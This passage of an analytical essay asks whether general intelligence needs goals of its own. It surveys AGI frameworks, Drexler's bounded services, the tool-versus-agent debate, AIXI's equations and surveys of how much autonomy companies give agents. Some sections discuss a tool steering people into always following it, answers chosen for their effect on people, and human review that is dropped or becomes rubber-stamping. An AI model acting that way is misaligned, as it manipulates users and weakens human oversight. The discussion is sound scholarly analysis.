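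Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI agent's actions never come from the history of its internal organization. A forum commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model has exactly such a history in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and in the text it is currently processing. This is a good reply to the claim as worded, but Roli and colleagues mean an organization that maintains itself, which weights don't do. They would still need to show why self-maintenance helps in finding uses for an object such as an engine block.

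### What recent systems can do

In 2023 Jaeger saw very little progress since the 1950s on common sense, ambiguity and the other hard items on Roitblat's list, but the results that Barandiaran and Almendros collect suggest otherwise. The Winograd schema challenge tests common sense by asking, for example, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." By 2023, researchers had declared the challenge obsolete, and language models had also passed harder common-sense tests. They could explain jokes too, though with notable limitations.

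Those tests use language and pictures, for which human records are plentiful. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the coconut problem, because its interactive puzzles come without instructions and players have to discover what the objects do and what counts as winning. Barandiaran and Almendros cited it in 2025 as an example of a task that is easy for people but hard for language models. They also noted that rapid progress had forced the test's makers to release harder versions twice that year, in March and July.

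If an AI system with no life to protect did well on the puzzles, that would be evidence against the idea that a system needs a life to protect before it can work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the system could mend a ceiling with a cork and duct tape, because the puzzles take place on a screen and their designers decided what counts as winning.

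### Competence or a point of view

Jaeger could dismiss all these results as mimicry, but he makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that algorithms can't compete with people on tasks that involve ambiguity or require common sense or a change of perspective. Test results can contradict this claim because it is a prediction about performance. The second is that an algorithm has no point of view, because nothing is good or bad for it. High scores don't refute this claim, since a system could get them without anything mattering to it.

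Roli and colleagues note that if nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observation, their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to take biological agency seriously, but it doesn't show that algorithms must perform worse.

The argument is therefore more convincing about having a point of view than about competence. If the thesis were also right about competence, any general AI would need interests of its own. Bruiger warns that such a system would have its own will and that people might lose control of it. Roli and colleagues think this would defeat the purpose of creating AI as a beneficial technology.

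## Autonomy measured separately from breadth

The simplest reason to treat goal pursuit as separate from general intelligence is that knowing what brings about an outcome doesn't depend on wanting to cause or prevent it. The same knowledge is useful for either aim. A toxicologist, for example, knows both how to poison people and how to save them, and wanting to do either would add nothing to that knowledge.

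The case for separating goal pursuit from general intelligence is stronger when a person supplies the goal. Suppose a system can explain how to shorten a hospital's queues, cut its overtime bill or reopen a closed ward whenever somebody asks, but wants none of these things. Anyone who thinks it therefore lacks general intelligence should be able to name a task it would fail. One candidate is noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned, but a manager can ask the system every morning what problems it sees. Another is learning things that only a curious system would seek out, but that would limit how a system becomes intelligent, not what it can do afterwards. Legg and Hutter objected that nobody could observe intelligence in a system without an objective, but people can observe it by asking the system questions that serve their own objectives.

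But the system has to compare plans by their outcomes to identify the best one, and that comparison is the weakest form of goal pursuit. So this argument separates intelligence only from goals that a system keeps between tasks or sets for itself.

### Google DeepMind's two scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality, and grades autonomy on a separate scale. Performance runs from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and generality is either narrow or general. A "Competent" general system, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The paper rated ChatGPT in 2023 as general but only "Emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled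 person. According to Lassiter and Bent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the two-way split between narrow and general and proposed their graded scale of generality instead.

The framework judges what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. A model that never left the laboratory could therefore qualify as AGI by answering test questions. The autonomy scale describes how people and AI divide the work:

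| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Typing in a text editor | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Having a language model summarize documents | Expert narrow or emerging general AI |
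| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Expert narrow or competent general AI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance research on protein folding | Expert general AI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that runs by itself | Exceptional general AI or superintelligence |

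The last column links the two scales in only one direction. Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. Developers might build an AGI and not let it act autonomously, just as the owner of a fully self-driving car might still drive it for pleasure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role, from operator to observer.

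The examples also show that this scale doesn't measure goal pursuit. The chess program at level 3 picks every move for its outcome, while a program like AlphaFold, which would fit level 4, only predicts protein shapes. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the levels describe how people deploy a system, not the system's own capacity for self-direction. This is correct. If people give a very capable system little independence, its level doesn't show whether it would pursue goals of its own if they gave it more.

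### Goals on the list of abilities

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues give a more detailed account of capability. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose testing AI systems on each faculty and comparing the results with those of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The paper includes only hypothetical profiles of results, with no scores for real systems.

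Burnell and colleagues describe executive functions as abilities that make goal-directed behavior possible, and the first on their list is "the ability to set and maintain goals". Their framework therefore treats goals as part of capability, whereas the 2023 framework mentioned them mainly under autonomy. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

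Having an ability is different from using it unasked. A tester could ask what a new hospital director should aim for in the first year, and a good answer would show skill at setting goals, even if the system never sets any for itself. Maintaining a goal is harder to show this way, because the system has to stick to one through a long test, but the tester can still supply that goal. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's cognitive capabilities from its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do. Similarly, according to *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, a system could have the listed faculties without exercising them autonomously.

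Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests that psychologists give to people, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that draws on more than a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
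|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The item closest to goal pursuit is planning, which is part of reasoning. It means devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, but the examiner chooses the goal and the system only has to produce the plan. Long-term memory storage includes "personalization adherence", which means applying a user's preferences consistently over time without reminders. That takes some persistence, but the preferences are the user's. No item requires the system to have its own goals, so a system could score 100% without doing anything between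 tests.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three separate properties, but it puts planning under autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues count it as an executive function. A developer who wanted intelligence without autonomy would therefore leave planning out under the first classification and keep it under the other two.

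### Learning speed instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalize. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though both would score the same on a test of skill. A model that does well on mathematics because its training data contained nearly every kind of problem would therefore look less impressive by Chollet's measure than by that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

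This definition involves goals because measuring skill at a task requires a standard of success, but the tester can set that standard. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* notes that ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzle tests, measures how quickly a system learns but not whether it chooses to learn. Still, if a learner that chose its own exercises needed far fewer of them to reach the same skill, setting goals would make it more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A test of finished skills wouldn't measure that improvement.

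### The Oracle of Delphi

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models are already generally intelligent. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego.

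They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. They think the leading models have reached the first two levels. They don't share Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning, and argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took one.

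They concede that these models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. "But intelligence does not require autonomy", they write, in a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, "understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when queried". Johnson adds that, in their view, growing autonomy makes AI systems more urgent to govern but no more intelligent.

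The oracle lacks initiative and goals of its own, but it may still pursue a goal while it answers. To tell a general how to win a war, it would have to compare strategies by their likely results. So the example counts against Roli and colleagues' requirement that a system set its own goals, but not against McCarthy's definition.

Will Conner, the reader who quotes the passage on Daily Nous, thinks it is too quick. He suggests that any generally intelligent system may need to be able to carry knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He also points out that autonomy could be necessary for intelligence without being part of what intelligence is. The logical point is fair, but "new goals" is ambiguous. A model asked to contain an unfamiliar disease may form the subgoal of first finding out how it spreads. People can also decide for themselves that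 the disease is worth containing, and Conner would need to explain why generality requires that ability too.

Another Daily Nous reader, Daniel Story, observes that the authors define general intelligence by what people can do and then dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric. A similar objection applies to goals, because deciding what is worth doing is arguably a cognitive task that people do every day. The definition covers "almost all" tasks, so it could exclude this one, but the authors would have to justify the exclusion.

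Other critics deny that good performance shows intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls the definition circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", and too broad because it can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry. He also thinks it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics, instead of its essence, which he takes to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He compares AI to stage magic, where better methods only make the illusion more convincing.

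Even if Feser is right that computers can't reason, his definition as stated here doesn't mention goals either. Something that formed concepts and reasoned from them without pursuing anything would satisfy it. So his dispute with Chen and colleagues is about whether the models really think, and it doesn't support the view that general intelligence needs goals. The same is true of Vannacci's (2026) letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*. It argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text explains their behavior without any intelligence. That argument seems too broad, since a complete account of how neurons work might then show that people aren't intelligent.

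The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question in the *Nature* headline. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. It also criticizes moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests characters like Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Those characters have projects of their own, so a reader who hears that AGI has arrived could easily assume that language models do too. If intelligence is a tangle of abilities, measuring goal pursuit directly is more useful than arguing about whether it is part of intelligence.

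### Any goal, or no goal

People sometimes cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as proof that intelligence and goals are separate. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other.

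Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent can have almost any goal, which doesn't imply that intelligence can exist without goals. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and the thesis is about agents that already have ends. Someone who believes that every general intelligence must pursue goals can therefore accept it completely.

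The orthogonality thesis gives some indirect support to separating goal pursuit from general intelligence. If intelligence doesn't determine a system's final goal, something else must, such as training or a line of code, and perhaps a designer could leave that out. The thesis doesn't cover whether the rest of the system would still work.

### General capability from many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could be general without having long-term goals. In his model, "Comprehensive AI Services", general capability comes from a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. In a hospital, one service might read X-rays, another draft letters and a third plan rosters. Developing new services is itself a service, so if the hospital opens a sleep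 clinic, the collection can produce the software it needs. The collection as a whole can handle almost any task, but no part of it needs a goal that outlasts its own task. Drexler didn't deny that people could build broad agents with long-term goals, but he argued that they could get the benefits of general AI without doing so.

The main objection to Drexler's account is that some work doesn't divide into bounded tasks. Someone running a hospital for a year has to notice that parking problems are causing missed appointments, and that the missed appointments are hurting the budget. A single system with all of this information might do the job better than many services that each had only part of it. Developers have also achieved much of today's breadth with single large models rather than collections of specialized ones. This counts against Drexler's account of where breadth would come from,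 but less against his view of goals, since a broad model can still do a bounded task, such as translating a letter, and then stop.

Managers could also connect the services themselves. If they gave the combined system a standing instruction to keep the hospital solvent, it would pursue a long-term goal that none of the services had.

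## Why tools tend to be turned into agents

Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of general AI from services that don't keep long-term goals. Several writers accept that a broadly capable system could leave all action to people, but they expect developers and users to turn such systems into agents because agents are faster, cheaper or better at learning.

### A map that doesn't drive the car

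The debate goes back to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he explained why it would not recommend the institute, which worked on dangers from advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given the data D. A tool then displays A, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions, while an agent carries out A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. If programmers can keep the calculation separate from what the program does with the result,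 they can choose which kind of program to write.

Karnofsky's tool pursues a goal only for one request at a time and doesn't act on the answer, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might find two plans: killing everyone and curing every disease. A tool would display both, and a person could reject the first.

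Some people told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore research on making agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching them. He didn't deny in that reply that people would want to build agents.

Karnofsky had already discussed with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, how easily a tool could become an agent. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) considered a trivial "master" program, which people would now call a scaffold, that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that adding one would probably be easy. He also agreed that competing groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people, but he didn't think this mattered much, because the first reckless group to switch on such a powerful tool would probably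 win anyway. Earlier in the exchange, he had written that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless cars did prove hard to build, but the idea strongly appealed to Waymo and other companies.

### When showing a plan is also an action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cancer cure, scientists may have no way to check it. Designers might require plans that people can understand, but then the system would have to predict how people would react to its explanations.

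Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader in which someone asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This danger depends on what the system ranks. If it ranks treatments by cost and a fixed routine prints the list, the patient's reaction doesn't affect the ranking. If it also ranks explanations by their effects, giving an answer becomes an action selected for its outcome. Current chatbots are partly like this, because developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, which reinforces the kinds of explanation people rate highly.

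Yudkowsky also disputes Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. People mostly notice the software that requires their input, but in most cases getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If it looks for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources, one of the most useful of those resources is the tool itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to let the tool pursue that goal directly. The more capable the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan might not make this explicit, and could simply lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

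Despite its title, Armstrong's argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. Hospital software asked for the cheapest way to keep waits short might rank "let the software change the rosters" first, as a human consultant might. A commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only routes, while a system with broad knowledge could also consider changes to how people use it. The argument therefore gets stronger as tools gain broader knowledge.

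People would still have to accept the recommendation. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is mainly about the delay caused by human review. Suppose a trading system takes two seconds over each decision, one for the calculation and one for a person's review. Even if the calculation became instantaneous, each decision would still take one second, so the system could at most double its speed. More generally, by Amdahl's law, if a step takes a fraction h of the total time and nobody speeds it up, improving everything else can multiply the speed by at most 1/h.

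Dropping the review has no such limit, and the benefit grows as the calculation gets faster:

| Calculation | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 times faster |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 11 times faster |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 101 times faster |

At some point, a firm may prefer a system that makes slightly worse decisions but doesn't need a reviewer.

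This argument is weaker when review takes up little of the total time. A manager who spends ten minutes approving a roster for the whole week hardly slows the hospital down. But review can also require a lot of staff. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the pressure of operations was leading them to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

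Reviewers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later even weaker players did well by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

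### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

The other half of Gwern's argument is that agents will be better at working things out. He treats many choices during computation and training as actions, including which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard case and which examples to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more cat photos, and it will learn faster if it can select them. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself to win.

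Gwern's notion of agency is very broad. His examples include attention, a mechanism language models use to give some parts of a text more weight than others. But a model with attention can still be a pure predictor, as long as nobody selects its outputs for their effects. A program that chooses training examples does pursue the goal of reducing errors, but that goal can end with training, and the finished model can then work as a tool.

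Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except display answers, so its possible policies include all of a tool's, and its best policy must score at least as high as the tool's best. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and has to look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

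The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, not the systems developers will get. Searching a larger set of policies usually takes more work, and Gwern concedes that training can require much more computing power. The proof also doesn't show that agents are safe, because by the same reasoning the most harmful policy in A must be at least as harmful as the most harmful policy in T.

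The proof also leaves out the people who use a tool. A hospital manager can carry out a tool's plan, so the practical comparison is between an agent and a tool with a manager. The agent may still be faster or cheaper, but that is the economic argument again. The agent's extra actions also don't have to serve its own goals. For example, an agent can move nurses between shifts, which a tool can't do, to meet a target set by the hospital board.

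### An intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he notes that an ordinary person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter. The forklift supplies strength for whatever the driver wants to move. He thinks a pretrained language model similarly supplies intelligence to any person or program that uses it. Almost any problem that people can pose and answer digitally can be framed as predicting how a text continues. For example, someone could give a future model a year's physics papers and ask it to predict the next one.

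Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind an agent built on GPT-4 goes into pretraining, and the rest into turning the model into an agent. He argues that a model can take trillions of training steps on stored text, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward at each step.

However, the share of computing used for a stage of training doesn't show how much ability that stage adds. AlphaGo gained abilities from learning to win that it had not gained from predicting human moves. Barak's estimate also describes the models of 2023, and reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training.

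He doesn't deny that people will build agents, or claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. His estimate strengthens the economic argument for agents. If pretraining takes 99.9% of the computing, a developer who already has a broad predictor can turn it into an agent with about a thousandth of the computing used to train the predictor. One commenter pointed out that people were already doing this with AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop, and that competition encouraged it.

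### Planning that people want, and planning that they get anyway

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers why developers might build systems that do agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make plans and carry them out. He gives most weight to the usefulness of such planning. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions for their likely results, often in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. Even forecasting might benefit from planning what data to gather.

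Carlsmith also thinks that available techniques might favor planners. The most efficient way to automate many tasks that have little training data might be to train a general planner and adapt it to each task, including those that don't require planning. He compares this to making tables when the only available material is flammable wood. People would have a reason to make flammable tables even if they would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

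Finally, training a system for another task, such as predicting text, might produce planning inside it without the developers intending this or even being able to tell.

If developers build planners because they are useful or cheap, laws or caution could change that decision. But a broad system might pursue goals even when everyone involved wanted only a tool, if planning emerges by itself. That would tie breadth to goal pursuit much more closely, but Carlsmith relies more on usefulness. He writes that it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

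Carlsmith gives several reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, at least at the level of performance systems had reached when he wrote. Specialized systems may also need less planning. And people have often wrongly assumed that a machine needs the same abilities as a person to do the same task. For example, many might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but he thought it unclear whether the models that wrote such code planned at all.

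Dividing the work among several systems doesn't necessarily avoid planning. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen plan into tasks. As with Drexler's services, the combined system can have a goal that none of its parts has. A person could do the legal and ethical check instead, but this would limit the combined system only if that person sometimes rejected a plan.

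All of this concerns planning for some objective, which may last for only one task. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the system to have chosen the objective.

### What companies have done since 2023

Companies have moved toward agents since AutoGPT, but unevenly. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organizations. About a fifth of all organizations were scaling up coding agents, and 32% had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

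Companies have been slower to remove people from decisions. PYMNTS, which studies business technology, found that 89% of large US companies used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks, with or without approval. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives and found that 10% of organizations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. When choosing AI products, the executives cared more about security, risk management and corporate rules than about cost or speed of deployment.

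Some companies have even become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a change in who responded, and 56% is still a majority.

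These surveys use different questions and rely on executives' accounts of their own companies, so their figures don't form a single trend. Using an agent somewhere in a business is also much easier than relying on agents throughout it. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Another 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a few agents. Growth was concentrated in repetitive, low-risk work that pays off quickly, such as customer support, IT and software development.

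Developers' stated aims, such as those in OpenAI's charter and in Silver and Sutton's essay, point more clearly toward agents. Cisco, which uses AI to build other products, wants 70% of its products to be written entirely by AI by the end of 2027, according to Inc. Russia. But its president, Jeetu Patel, said nobody had settled who is responsible for an agent's actions. He also said OpenClaw, an assistant for autonomous work, had caught on quickly with technically skilled users but was too complicated for everyone else.

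So the economic half of Gwern's prediction has been more accurate about companies adopting agents than about them removing human review. The surveys measure how much independence companies give agents, not whether agents set their own goals. They also don't measure how closely people check what they approve, so a manager who studies every plan and one who clicks "accept" without reading would both count as giving human approval.

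## Prediction and planning in AIXI, an idealized agent

Companies usually build an agent by adding a way to act to an existing model. It is hard to tell whether the finished system's knowledge stays separate from its goal, because both may be spread over the same billions of parameters. AIXI, the idealized agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, is easier to analyze because its predictor and planner have separate places in a single equation.

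### Prediction without any action

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published the predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964 and proved its main guarantee in 1978. To predict the next bit in a string of 0s and 1s, it treats every program that reproduces the string so far as a hypothesis about the string's source. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The predicted probability of a 1 is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that print a 1 next.

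If the string so far is 010101, a 10-bit program might print "01" forever, and a 15-bit program might print "010101" and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight, so based on these two programs alone, the chance that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer matches the string and is excluded. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever print another bit.

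The guarantee is easiest to prove when the true source is a program that prints one definite string. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. That program's weight alone gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−K). The predictor's probability for the whole string is also the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct bit. Each time it guesses wrong, it has given the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves. More than K mistakes would push the product below 2^(−K), so the predictor can make at most K. If a 100-bit program generates the string, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, even over a trillion bits.

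For a source with some randomness, let μ be the true probabilities and M the predictor's. Solomonoff's bound is then:

Σ E[(M(next bit is 1) − μ(next bit is 1))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), summed over all rounds

E is the average over the strings that the source might produce, and the factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) calls this bound the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. Because the infinite sum stays below a fixed limit, its terms must shrink toward zero, so the predictions approach the true odds. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), the result extends easily to predictions several steps ahead.

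Neither version of the bound involves an action or a reward. The source prints the same bits whatever the predictor outputs, so the predictor can't improve its record by influencing them. Both versions require that some program describe the source. The choice of machine that runs the programs matters little because it changes the number of errors only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

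### The equation from the inside out

Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. In cycle k, with m as the last cycle of its life, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

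The braces show what each operation ranges over. The innermost sum, at the far right, is Solomonoff's predictor, except that each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Each program is therefore a hypothesis about how the environment responds. The sum covers every program that would print exactly o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if the agent took the actions a₁ … aₘ, and it gives the weight of that one possible history. Programs that conflict with what has already happened contribute nothing, so AIXI learns by eliminating them, as Hutter writes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

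The expression rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward still to come in that history. Σ{oₘrₘ} averages this total over everything that might follow the last action, and max{aₘ} picks the last action with the highest average. The equation repeats these two steps backward to the present. The value of each earlier action therefore includes what the agent could achieve afterwards if it chose as well as possible, given what it would have observed by then. "Arg max" returns the best action instead of its value. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it considers an opponent's moves where AIXI considers chance outcomes.

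The last sum contains all of AIXI's knowledge, and its goal is entirely in the parentheses. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards with a utility function, which scores each whole history of actions and observations. The programs then have to predict only observations, and the agent still uses a universal mixture of these programs. For an agent that never stops, the utility function also has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can't matter much. Otherwise there might be no best policy.

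The goal can also be reversed. Leike and Hutter describe "AIXI's twin sister", which uses the same mixture but minimizes reward, or equivalently maximizes 1 − r. It gets the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure and AIXI gets the highest, although both start with the same predictions about the world and differ only in how they use them.

### One lever, two rewards

Suppose that a lamp either lights up or stays dark in each round, and that an agent can first pull a lever or leave it alone. If the agent leaves it alone, the lamp lights half the time. There are two hypotheses about pulling. The simpler one, which takes 2 bits to write down, is that a pull lights the lamp a quarter of the time. The other takes 3 bits and puts the figure at three quarters. (AIXI's own programs leave nothing to chance, but Leike and Hutter give an equivalent form of the mixture whose hypotheses can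 be probabilities like these.)

The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the simpler hypothesis. Suppose someone pulls the lever once and the lamp lights. The chance of this was 1/4 under the simpler hypothesis and 3/4 under the other, so the odds become 2 × 1/4 to 1 × 3/4, or 2 to 3.

One agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the lamp lights, and a second agent gets 1 whenever it stays dark. With a single round left to play, they choose as follows:

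| | Before the trial pull | After the trial pull |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 2-bit hypothesis | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the 3-bit hypothesis | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| Chance of light if the agent pulls | 0.417 | 0.55 |
| Chance of light if it doesn't | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent rewarded for light | Leaves the lever alone | Pulls |
| Agent rewarded for darkness | Pulls | Leaves the lever alone |

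The trial changes each agent's choice, and the two agents choose differently from each other both before and after it. The first four rows are the same for both agents because the probabilities were calculated without using rewards.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

The two agents' beliefs will soon diverge if the game continues. The agent rewarded for light keeps pulling the lever and learns how it works. The agent rewarded for darkness leaves it alone. Without a pull, the lamp lights half the time under either hypothesis, so this agent's odds stay at 2 to 3. If pulling actually lights the lamp only a quarter of the time, the agent gets darkness in 50% of rounds when it could have had it in 75%.

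An agent that planned only one round ahead would never correct this. AIXI plans to the end of its life, so it can take into account the value of what it would learn. Another pull would lower the expected reward in that round by 0.05, but discovering that the simpler hypothesis is true would bring an extra 0.25 in every later round. With enough rounds left, AIXI would pull again.

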